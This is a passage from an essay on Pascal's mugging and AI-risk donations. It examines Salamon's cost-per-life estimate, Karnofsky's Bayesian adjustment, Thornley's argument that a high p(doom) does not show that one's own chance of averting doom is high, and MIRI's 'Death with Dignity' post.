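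A blogger who covered the talk live for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending. That would make it p(doom), but it is the chance of averting doom, and the action in question is all the current work on AI risk taken together. Salamon's p(doom) was much higher. Suppose the last row of the table means that humanity would owe 30% of its chance of safeguards to current work. Without that work, the chance of safeguards would be 28% instead of 40%, and the subtraction goes like this:

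p(doom) without current work = 0.64 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 46%

p(doom) with current work = 0.64 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 38%

The difference is Salamon's 7%, or 7.7% before rounding.

One commenter on the appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, calculated that saving eight lives per dollar means each dollar has a one in a billion chance of averting human extinction. Doubling the Institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting it, which the commenter did not find obviously crazy. Another commenter pointed out that the large number in the calculation is only the world's present population. Salamon's result therefore does not depend on counting trillions of future people.

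She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. Some years later she said her estimate had come down but was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

It is hard to make the work look expensive by disputing the inputs. If all four probabilities are half as large as Salamon thought, the estimate falls by a factor of 16, to half a life per dollar. A much more sceptical commenter on the appeal gave the Institute's approach a 0.1% chance of success, and thought that success would remove 90% of the risk. That is an expected reduction of 0.09% of the risk, which still works out at about $20 per life if p(doom) is 46% and the work costs $60 million.

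Salamon's method also leaves out the possibility that the work does harm, because multiplying probabilities can never give a negative number. The LessWrong post gives an example of such harm. It suggests that AI might turn out to be "clean", meaning that it follows from a few provable principles, but is more likely to be "messy" and to depend on experiment. The Institute worked on the clean kind. If it discouraged research on the messy kind and AI turned out messy, the world would be less prepared, and a donation might cause more deaths than it prevented. An estimate of the work's net effect on risk would have to subtract this possible harm.

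Dividing by $60 million also relies on the unstated assumption that the next dollar achieves as much as the average dollar. A donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If the best researchers already have salaries, or the Institute cannot find anyone else worth hiring, it might achieve very little even though the $60 million was well spent.

### Why a bigger claim can be worth less

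In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected to treating the output of a rough formula as the expected value, though not to maximising expected value itself. People who rely on such formulas in this way often apply a discount for error, and say the answer is still excellent even if a charity wastes 75% of its money or the whole analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong. Karnofsky had met many who used this reasoning to conclude that the best charities must be those working against human extinction, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

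He thought this had absurd consequences. Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you followed the formula, you would let the child drown and give the money to research. Charities would also have a reason to be secretive, because publishing details of their work might reveal that they achieve less than the theoretical estimate.

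His clearest example was a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews on the website Yelp, averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200, averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the restaurant with 200 reviews, although its average is lower. Karnofsky did not know how Yelp ranked restaurants, but BeerAdvocate, a site for rating beers, published its formula. It treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. Applied to the same figures, the formula gives:

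3 reviews averaging 5 stars: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97

200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 ≈ 4.70

This is a Bayesian adjustment. It pulls an estimate towards what one believed beforehand, and it pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable.

Estimates of what charities achieve don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell needed another way to measure reliability. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics. In his write-up, the prior, which describes how much good actions usually do, and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A curve's standard deviation measures how wide it is, and its variance is the standard deviation squared. The adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance.

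Karnofsky's post for GiveWell applies this to Pascal's mugging. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that an action has a value of *X*, but the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so its error has a standard deviation of *X* as well. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets a weight of 1/*X*²:

adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1)

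| Claimed value | Share of the weight that the claim gets | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/101 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 1/10,001 | about 0.01 |

The adjusted value is highest when *X* is 1. Beyond that point, a claim ten times larger is worth about a tenth as much. A mugger therefore loses by raising the offer, whereas under the leverage penalty the mugger just gains nothing. Karnofsky thought this was right, and that a threat to harm one person should worry us more than a threat to harm 100, and a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people less than either.

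The table also shows that an improvised discount can be too small even when it sounds very cautious. Someone who hears a claim of 1,000,000 and assumes it is 99.99% likely to be worthless will still value the action at 100, whereas the formula values it at one millionth.

The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1 for every claim, an estimate of 100 would have an adjusted value of 50, and larger claims would always be worth more. It is reasonable to assume that the error grows when a mugger makes up a number, but for a charity it depends on where the number came from. Karnofsky also could not use the formula to correct Salamon's figure, because he did not think anyone could write down the right prior for charities. He relied on intuition instead, and said he trusted his intuitions about such cases more than he trusted the model.

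### The optimizer's curse

GiveWell's title says that expected value estimates mislead "even when they're unbiased", meaning even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. The well-known reason is the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) credits Smith and Winkler with first recognising it formally, in 2006.

Suppose 100 charities all do exactly 10 units of good per dollar, and an honest analyst estimates each of them with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates will average about 10, but the highest will typically be about 17.5. A donor who picks that charity expects 17.5 units per dollar and gets 10. Smith and Winkler call such a gap "postdecision surprise". The gap here comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate, not from anyone exaggerating.

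If the analyst knows some charities well and others badly, the top of the list will mostly be charities from the second group, because their estimates vary more. Estimates for AI research are much rougher than those for mosquito nets, so we should expect some AI research projects to come out on top even if none of them deserves to.

The curse does not show that a donor should choose something else. If every estimate is equally rough, a Bayesian adjustment lowers them all without changing their order, and the charity with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The order changes only when some estimates are rougher than others. Karnofsky's follow-up post for GiveWell, from November 2011, therefore recommends that donors set a minimum for estimated cost-effectiveness and then choose among the charities that pass it by how solid the evidence is. Coverage Critic treats the curse as a serious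 problem but objects to this kind of remedy, arguing that it is a mistake to try to understand all uncertainty in terms of precise probabilities.

### How sceptical the prior has to be

Yudkowsky commented under the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post that something was wrong with its charts. In one of them the prior is centred on 0 and the estimate on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula settles on 5, a value that is wildly improbable according to both. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who got such a result should admit to being confused, instead of multiplying the curves together and believing the answer. (Another reader had assumed that the charts were artificial examples, meant only to show at a glance what the adjustment does.)

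*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply from March 2013, turned this into a general objection. With a normal prior, a true value ten standard deviations from the mean has a probability density about 10<sup>−22</sup> times that of the mean, which might as well be zero, according to the reply. Someone who starts with that prior has practically ruled out the existence of an outstanding charity before looking at any charities.

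The model also treats each estimate as very weak evidence. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is only 1.65 times as likely when the true value is 10 as when it is 0. The ratio is the same for an estimate of 100 with an error of 100, when the true values compared are 100 and 0. The decline in the table therefore comes from combining very weak evidence with a prior that hardly any evidence could overcome.

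Priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability, weaken the result. Karnofsky had said that his conclusions would also hold for a log-normal prior, in which charities differ by multiples instead of fixed amounts. According to the reply, however, the expected value under such a prior is higher than the midpoint. Suppose a charity is equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse than a typical one. The midpoint on a scale of multiples is a typical charity, but the expected value is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or about five times typical. When an estimate is rough, the best possibilities contribute most of the expected value, so uncertainty lowers it less than it would with bell curves.

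Past experience also counts against the normal prior. The reply quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. In a normal distribution, only one result in hundreds of billions lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so donors who relied on this prior would have dismissed vaccination as too good to be true. Shulman adds a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a decent chance of a long future, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, are immensely cost-effective. The prior rules out anything that cost-effective, so it implies that humanity is doomed, and an assumption about how charities are distributed is poor grounds for that conclusion.

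The reply then calculates how unlikely Salamon's estimate would have to be before a donor should ignore it. Assume that spending on AI risk either saves eight lives per dollar, as she estimates, or saves none, and that a good aid charity saves a life for $1,000. If Salamon is right, $1,000 spent on AI risk saves 8,000 lives. The aid charity is better only if the probability that she is right is below 1 in 8,000, which the reply rounds to 1 in 10,000.

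This is the kind of argument Karnofsky was attacking, because it assumes that a probability of 1 in 10,000 allows generously for error. Testing that assumption requires a prior over how many lives charities save, and the reply proposes one whose tail shrinks much more slowly than a bell curve's. Under this prior, every charity saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, and the proportion that saves at least *x* lives is (10/*x*)<sup>1.5</sup>. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, as good aid charities do, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The reply argues that if reasoning can pick out the best charity in a thousand, perhaps it can also pick out the best in a thousand of those.

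But the reply used 100,000 as its figure for existential risk, whereas Salamon's estimate comes to eight million lives per $1 million. Even on the same prior, which the reply considers reasonable, only one charity in about 700 million is that good. Raising the probability from 1 in 700 million to 1 in 8,000 takes evidence that favours her estimate by roughly 90,000 to one.

Some of that evidence is easy to get. As noted in the reply, nearly all the charities in such a distribution are obviously not trying to do anything on this scale. Suppose only one in 10,000 works on threats to the whole of humanity, and only those could save so many lives. Learning that a charity is one of them then provides evidence of 10,000 to one, which leaves a factor of nine to account for. The one in 10,000 is invented, and a different guess would leave a different factor. The remaining evidence has to be about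 the particular charity, such as whether its staff are competent and its research bears on the problem.

The reply adds, as a less important criticism, that analysts usually have priors of their own. If Salamon had already lowered her estimate to 30% because projects like hers tend to fail, a donor who lowers the final figure for the same reason counts the failures twice. The warning is fair, but it doesn't much help a donor who doesn't know how she arrived at the 30%.

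### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky had already responded to several of these objections in 2011, and the reply quotes him. He granted that his model did not fully match reality, but said nobody had yet proposed a better one that led to different conclusions. He thought the important question was whether the probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. He expected his conclusions to hold if it does; otherwise, the mugger can always win by naming a larger number. The prior with the exponent of 1.5 meets this condition, and it makes Salamon's estimate harder to believe than a more modest one, though not nearly as hard as a bell curve would.

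Karnofsky was also sceptical for a reason that did not depend on any curve. Many past projects could have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, but few turned out to be. He therefore had a low prior even for claims like a 1% chance of saving the world. The reply's objection is that a few failures prove little when each project had only a modest chance of success. If ten projects each had a 10% chance of visibly succeeding, all ten would fail 35% of the time. Ten failures are thus only about three times as likely if such projects never work as if they work one time in ten. Karnofsky would need a much longer list of failures to justify a probability of success as low as one in thousands, and neither side had counted the failures.

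In a comment under the 2013 post, Karnofsky said that he and its author agreed on the main point, that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor is enough to justify supporting it. He thought Bayesian adjustment defeats the case for a charity only when that case relies on the size of the stakes instead of a strong argument that the charity can make a difference. The two sides still disagreed about how strong the argument had to be and whether the Institute had one.

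### Did the Singularity Institute rely on a mugging?

Karnofsky had assessed the Institute in a May 2012 LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He found its arguments wrong and poorly made, and suspected that they would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe if people accepted them. He also thought the Institute had several features that he associated with ineffective organisations, and concluded that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating. Yet he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further.

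Some donors argued that even an infinitesimal chance of the Institute being right was enough, but Karnofsky noted in the post that the Institute's prominent representatives seemed to reject this argument too. Yudkowsky had done so in his comment on the 2011 post. In the discussion under the GiveWell post, he said that he had told his colleagues "over and over" to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts, and that people who couldn't argue for a medium probability shouldn't bother. He thought that multiplying a huge stake by a small probability was an attempt to shut down debate, and said that when people try this, it is reasonable to suspect that further debate would go against them.

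Yudkowsky did not think his own case for AI safety needed such an argument. He believed that smarter-than-human AI had a very large probability of an extremely large impact, and added that he didn't think "there's nothing that can be done about that". Only the last remark concerns whether anyone can affect the outcome, and it is a much weaker claim than a medium probability of success.

Another commenter noticed the gap and asked what people should do if they thought the Institute had only a small chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky suggested looking for a project with a better chance. If they couldn't find one, they should give money to whoever seemed most competent and gamble on something interesting happening. This is hard to reconcile with his advice not to bother without a medium probability, unless he meant it only for what advocates say in public.

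By Salamon's figures, the Institute's supporters could have met his standard, since a 7% chance for the field as a whole is not tiny. But she had the least evidence for that number. She could base the 80% chance that someone would build advanced AI on trends in computing and the opinions of many researchers, but the 40% and the 30% concerned safeguards that nobody had designed and research that had barely begun.

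Karnofsky later became much more interested in these risks. In January 2014 he told Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and didn't think it important to distinguish them sharply from existential risks, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2014), the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. His later blog series, Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, argues that we should not demand overwhelming evidence before believing that AI could transform the world this century, partly because the century is already visibly unusual. In the terms of his 2011 model, he had changed his prior about AI.

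## A coin toss between heaven and hell

Two years before Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky complained that some people bring up Pascal as soon as they hear a large number, because they assume that a huge payoff must have a tiny probability. Defenders of AI safety make a similar complaint when they reply that p(doom) is too high for a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky's complaint was sound, but his main example involved a different kind of probability from p(doom).

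### Cryonics and the size of the payoff

*The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) begins with a conversation over lunch. Yudkowsky had remarked that known physics doesn't let anybody live forever, but that known physics may be wrong. If an infinite future is possible, he said, losing it would be worse than all of one's finite mistakes put together. His companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope of one day reviving them. People would raise it when somebody said that cryonics could give you a thousand more years of life.

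According to Yudkowsky, the size of the reward was never what was wrong with the wager. The trouble was that the Christian God is extremely improbable, and that other gods, just as improbable, would punish people for believing in him. Those who dismiss cryonics by mentioning Pascal assume that it has the same faults, without checking. Yudkowsky reconstructs their reasoning roughly like this:

1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
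2. So the argument for it works even if the probability is tiny.
3. So the probability is tiny.
4. So there is no point in thinking about it.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, just as a roof's ability to survive a hurricane is not evidence that a hurricane is coming. Yudkowsky repeatedly encountered this mistake, and in a later discussion he wrote three times, in capital letters, that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's wager.

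One of his readers estimated how likely cryonics is to succeed. The reader gave a 95% or higher chance that a preserved brain is enough to preserve a mind, an 80% chance that freezing keeps the necessary information, a 30% chance that a future society can recover it, and a 20% chance that the company keeps the body frozen and somebody bothers to revive it.

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05

The reader signed up for about $20 a month, and would have waited to get richer if it had cost ten times as much. The estimates are guesses, and another reader noticed that they leave out the chance of dying in a way that makes good preservation impossible. But 5% is the right kind of number for deciding whether to sign up, because it is the difference that signing up makes. People who aren't frozen have practically no chance of revival.

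### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), with a story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard was the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, in which each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. He wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, since it could lead to a bomb. Fermi replied "Nuts!", so Szilard and a more eminent friend, Isidor Rabi, went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emits neutrons when it splits. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

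Yudkowsky thinks the real lesson of this exchange is that Fermi should never have gone as low as 10%, rather than that a low probability should be multiplied by a huge stake. In his view, known physics suggested that a chain reaction would work, and only an undiscovered fact could have made it impossible. He also suspects that Fermi made the number up, and would have said 1% or one in 10,000 if he had expected Rabi's answer.

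Some ways of arriving at such a number look respectable. You can list all the things that have to happen and multiply their probabilities, while leaving out other routes to the same result. Or you can put Szilard in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them, nearly all of whom are wrong. Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning that would ruin the planet if it really were in danger.

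He soon published a partial retraction, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013). In it he accepted that every route to a bomb may have depended on the Earth having a significant amount of one isotope, uranium-235. In that case nuclear weapons came close to being impossible, and Fermi's 10% may have been reasonable, although Yudkowsky couldn't see why it should be 10% instead of 2% or 50%.

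So the story may not show that Fermi estimated badly, but Rabi was still right that nobody should ignore a 10% chance of death. His comparison with pneumonia assumes that someone can reduce the risk, though. A patient with a 10% chance of dying has good reason to get excited because a doctor may be able to help. Fermi's 10% was the probability of a fact about uranium, which no effort could change. Szilard could only hope to change what people did about it, and his chance of doing so was a separate number, which nobody mentions in the quoted conversation.

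Yudkowsky does mention that number, in an excuse he imagines Fermi making. The imagined Fermi protests that a long list of things must all be true before there are nuclear weapons and "our own efforts actually made a difference". Yudkowsky is right to object if Fermi makes up a tiny probability to end the conversation. But someone deciding how to spend the next few years ought to ask whether their efforts would make a difference.

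### Ice cream and extinction

The usual replies on behalf of AI safety cite the same kind of number as Fermi did. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* answers that disaster is "quite plausible, and maybe even probable". *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to do as much good as they can), says that worries about Pascal are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

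*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which appeared in Ozy Brennan's newsletter Thing of Things, makes the case at greater length. For a magazine article, its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. The author, if pressed, would say about 1%. That isn't a Pascalian number either, since about 1% of people have red hair and about 1% speak Korean as their first language. People working on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries, by contrast, would find it absurd to be asked whether their technology might kill everyone.

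The essay compares a 10% chance of extinction to the chance of getting free ice cream at a library that gives it away one day a week. If you can't remember which day it is, dropping in is still sensible. But the one-in-seven chance of ice cream, like the 5% for cryonics, is the chance that doing something gets you what you want, whereas the 10% is the chance of extinction if things go on as they are. To judge whether safety work is worth doing, you would also need to know how likely it is to make a difference.

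*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes in its summary, as support for its case, that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. But they choose precautions they expect to work. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive makes sense because seat belts save lives in crashes. If seat belts did nothing, there would be no reason to wear one even if the chance of a crash were one in ten.

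In fairness, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws a practical conclusion about regulation, arguing that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction justifies heavy oversight, much as uncertainty about climate change didn't justify waiting. This is advice for governments, which can do much more than the paper's readers can. A commenter who works in AI safety broadly agreed with the paper but suggested a stronger version of the objection, in which the risk is considerable but a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

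### The stranger's offer

Thornley invented a story in which these two probabilities are far apart. Everybody knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time, and that everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger tells you that he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people.

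You say this seems a lot like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the outcome he is offering to prevent is not improbable, with p(hell) at 50%.

The stranger is right about p(hell), and his offer is still a mugging. To see why, let *B* stand for a bajillion, and suppose that a lying stranger has no effect on the coin. Paying him helps only if he is honest *and* the coin would otherwise have landed tails:

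p(hell) if you keep your wallet = 1/2

p(hell) if you hand it over = 1/2 × (1 − 1/*B*)

chance that you make the difference = 1/2 × 1/*B* = 1 in 2 bajillion

Ten bajillion people multiplied by a one in two bajillion chance comes to five people in expectation. Sending five more people to heaven is well worth a wallet, so someone who maximises expected value hands theirs over. We have to treat each person's fate as worth some large but finite amount, because if heaven and hell last forever, the stake is infinite and the story becomes Pascal's wager.

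Changing p(hell) has little effect on your chance of making the difference. If hell were certain, that chance would be one in a bajillion, only twice as high as before. For it to be 1 in 1,000 with p(hell) at 50%, the stranger would have to convince you that there was a 1 in 500 chance that he could fix the coin, and p(hell) is no evidence of that.

One reader on LessWrong said they might hand over the wallet, because in a situation that crazy they would no longer trust their ordinary beliefs, and God might be testing their character. Thornley asked whether God was what made the situation crazy, since a stranger making wild promises isn't very strange. The reader saw the point, and agreed that it would also be a mugging if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and a stranger offered to stop it in exchange for a wallet.

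The two probabilities are easy to confuse because the original mugging doesn't separate them. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people himself, using powers that he almost certainly doesn't have. There is a danger only if he has those powers and means what he says, and in that case paying him removes it. The probability of the catastrophe is therefore about the same as the chance of averting it by paying, and it doesn't matter much which one we call tiny. God's coin, by contrast, is a danger whether or not the stranger is lying, and so is AI if the people who worry about it are right.

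### The missing premise

The reply on behalf of AI safety, as people usually give it, is very short:

1. p(doom) is high.
2. Therefore, AI safety work is not a Pascal's mugging.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one isn't valid, because the stranger can argue in exactly the same way from a true premise about hell to a false conclusion about his offer. A valid version needs two more premises, one about what makes something a mugging and one about what you can do:

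1. Giving up money or a career to prevent a catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging only if your chance of averting the catastrophe is tiny.
2. p(doom) is high.
3. If p(doom) is high, your chance of averting doom is high.
4. So your chance of averting doom is high. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So giving up money or a career for AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging for you. (From 1 and 4.)

Premise 3 is the missing premise. The stranger needs a matching claim, that if p(hell) is high, you have a high chance of getting everyone into heaven, and that claim is false. The chance of saving the world doesn't have to be high, since 1 in 1,000 would be enough to avoid the objection. But even that doesn't follow from a high p(doom).

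The arithmetic from the alley shows what else is needed. For an action that can't cause the catastrophe,

chance of averting doom = p(doom) × probability that the action works if doom is otherwise coming

If p(doom) is 10% and an action has a 1% chance of working, its chance of averting doom is 1 in 1,000. If the action has a 1 in 10 million chance of working, its chance of averting doom falls to 1 in 100 million. A survey can help estimate p(doom), but the missing premise is about the action's chance of working.

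Saying that one's chance is surely not *that* small is not enough to supply the premise. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) criticises a similar habit among people who think the far future should be a priority. When critics say there is little evidence for some claim about the future, these people reply that it deserves at least a 1% probability, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake. The post's counterexample is the hypothesis that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time, which nobody gives a 1% probability. Countless claims like it are possible and most of them exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have very low probabilities, and giving a particular one a higher probability requires an argument.

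The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people criticised, replied in a comment that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with. He thinks critics can't treat their own starting point as the default and demand that everyone else justify departing from it. That is a fair point, and it also applies to the missing premise. Someone who says that a donor's chance of averting doom is obviously one in a trillion has made up a number too. But a defender who uses p(doom) to answer the mugging objection relies on the missing premise, and so has to give some reason to believe it.

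A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas work on AI safety might also cause doom. The commenter said that most people in the field think some respected projects are increasing the risk, but that they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should take this into account. Even a high chance of averting doom isn't enough if the chance of causing it is about as high, because the net effect on risk could then be close to zero.

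### Whose chance of averting doom?

The most useful objection to Thornley came from a LessWrong commenter, who thought people usually give the short reply to a different kind of sceptic. This sceptic accepts that strong action against the risk would be feasible, but has heard much more about the stakes than about why the risk is real. The discussion is also usually about what society or the United States should do, and seldom about whether a particular person should change jobs. In that conversation, the commenter said, a high p(doom) is a sufficient answer.

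Thornley asked whether this meant that people tend to grant the missing premise. The commenter more or less agreed, saying that people think about AI risk as they think about other problems, without calculating how much their own actions change the probability. The commenter added that hardly anybody argues that doom is likely but that working to prevent it would be a mugging because it is so much harder to avert than other problems.

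Thornley then divided the question in two. He had mostly met the short reply when individuals worried that they were being mugged into working on AI safety. There it is invalid, and the premise that would repair it is "way too doubtful to leave implicit". When the worry is that the world or the US government is being mugged, the premise becomes:

*If p(doom) is high, then the chance that the world or the US government can avert doom is high.*

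He agreed that this could safely go unstated. The commenter, who certainly believes that society could greatly reduce the risk, was slightly more cautious and acknowledged that the matter could be disputed.

Arguing for a higher p(doom) can answer the Pascal's mugging objection in one case and fail in another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a sceptic accepts that an international treaty would remove 90% of the risk from AI, but thinks that p(doom) is one in a billion. The treaty then has slightly less than a one in a billion chance of averting doom. If you persuade the sceptic that p(doom) is 10%, that chance rises to 9%, and the objection no longer applies. Now suppose another sceptic is considering a donation that would remove a billionth of the risk. Persuading this person that p(doom) is 50% instead of 1% raises the donation's chance of averting doom from one in 100 billion to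 one in two billion, which is still small enough for the objection to apply.

Thornley doesn't think individuals are in the second sceptic's position, because he believes a person's chance of averting doom is high enough. But he treats this as a separate claim, which doesn't follow from p(doom).

Yudkowsky had given another answer to the question of whose chance matters. Under his 2013 post, a reader asked whether it would be bad reasoning to give $100 to MIRI because MIRI had a decent chance of reducing the risk and the money would raise that chance by a tiny amount. Yudkowsky said it would not, and the reader gave the $100. In a note he added to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he explains that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applies to whole projects, because each extra dollar adds only a tiny probability of success to any large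 effort that either succeeds or fails. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion.

This doesn't help the stranger, because his whole plan for saving everyone depends on his being honest. But a donor can use it to answer the objection without the missing premise. Under premise 1 of the longer argument, a tiny chance of averting the catastrophe is necessary for a mugging but not sufficient. Yudkowsky thinks the donor's tiny chance isn't a mugging if the project as a whole has a decent chance of working. A commenter on Thornley's post similarly argues that the objection fails if many such tiny contributions add up to a large change in p(doom). On either view, a defender still has to show that the project or the combined effort has a fair chance of working, which p(doom) doesn't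 show.

### Do the critics already mean this?

Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected Thornley of attacking a straw man. Everyone the reader knew who disliked giving to AI safety already focused on the chance of influencing the outcome, which they thought was too low. Thornley answered that this was his point, and that people should focus on that chance instead of p(doom). The reader agreed but still thought most people knew this already, and added that perhaps the two of them talked to different people.

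Thornley's story is directed at defenders who reply with p(doom), and there are plenty of them, as the posts about ice cream and small probabilities show. If the reader is right that the critics are already talking about influence, that is worse for these defenders, because their reply doesn't address the objection.

But critics don't all mean the same thing by "Pascal's mugging". *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* is written for people who find the risks "unproven and somewhat speculative", so a good argument that p(doom) is high would be relevant to them. Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, makes the comparison in a blog post criticising people who claim that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. Arguing that p(doom) is high would be an odd reply to him, since the people he is criticising already think it is about 100%.

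Other sceptics object less to the size of the number than to its source. They don't want politicians to base laws on subjective probabilities with no clear connection to a track record. Quoting a higher probability of doom won't satisfy them, and neither will quoting a higher chance of averting it if there is just as little evidence for that estimate.

### Four asteroids

The table uses the asteroid from the LessWrong discussion instead of God's coin to show all four combinations of a high or low p(doom) with a high or low chance of averting it. The numbers are invented. The asteroid has either a 50% or a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A stranger offers to stop it by willpower, and you think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he can. A space agency offers to send a spacecraft that would have a 50% chance of deflecting it.

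| | Low chance of averting doom | High chance of averting doom |
|---|---|---|
| **High p(doom): 50%** | The stranger wants your wallet. Chance of averting doom: 1 in 2 quadrillion | The agency wants money for its spacecraft. Chance of averting doom: 1 in 4 |
| **Low p(doom): 1 in 10,000** | The stranger wants your wallet. Chance of averting doom: 1 in 10 quintillion | The agency wants money for its spacecraft. Chance of averting doom: 1 in 20,000 |

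In both rows, the stranger's offer is a mugging and the agency's is not, even though doom is 5,000 times less likely in the bottom row. A chance of 1 in 20,000 is high only compared with the stranger's, but it is 50 times the one-in-a-million chance at which people already take precautions. If p(doom) were one in a quadrillion, the agency's offer would also be a mugging and would belong in the left-hand column with the stranger's.

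Everyone alive faces the same p(doom) from AI, so everyone is in the same row. But the head of an AI company and somebody with $20 to give away may be in different columns.

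## MIRI's forecast of near-certain doom

A high p(doom) is not enough to answer the mugging objection. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk puts the risk as high as 20% and that Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Yudkowsky thinks doom is nearly certain, and in April 2022 he wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". One of his readers concluded that the comparison with a Pascal's mugging had become appropriate after all.

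### Death with dignity

In a LessWrong post dated April 1, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, called "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and would not even try very hard. He concluded that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. According to a commenter who had checked with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, only the title and a closing exchange about April Fool's Day were jokes.

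Yudkowsky measured dignity in the log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of survival to the probability of doom. A project that doubles that ratio earns one bit of dignity, even if everyone dies anyway. If the probability of survival is 0.1%, one bit raises it to about 0.2%. That gain rounds to zero percent, but with eight billion lives at stake, it saves about eight million in expectation.

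Ten bits would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 50%. The first bit would add about 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 17, so each person's contribution is worth more if others contribute too. One commenter liked that this measure emphasises coordination. But a forecaster who expected the other nine bits would already have put survival above 0.1%, and Yudkowsky told his readers not to get their hopes up.

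He wrote that he fought hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, where the same effort changes the probability most, and that he was already trying a little less hard.

Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that if we all die unless a scheme works, we may as well assume that it works. He said people who do this once tend to do it again whenever they meet an unpleasant fact. After three assumptions with a 10% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the real one. He also thought such desperate schemes were usually harmful, in which case their net effect is to raise the risk. A commenter compared the people who make them to someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable, and then can't bear to give up as the evidence against it comes in.

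*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, kept the goal of maximising the log-odds but argued that the talk of dying was demotivating. In card games, playing to your outs means making the moves that win if the right card turns up. This framing may be better for morale, but it does not make the necessary luck any more likely.

### A mugging after all?

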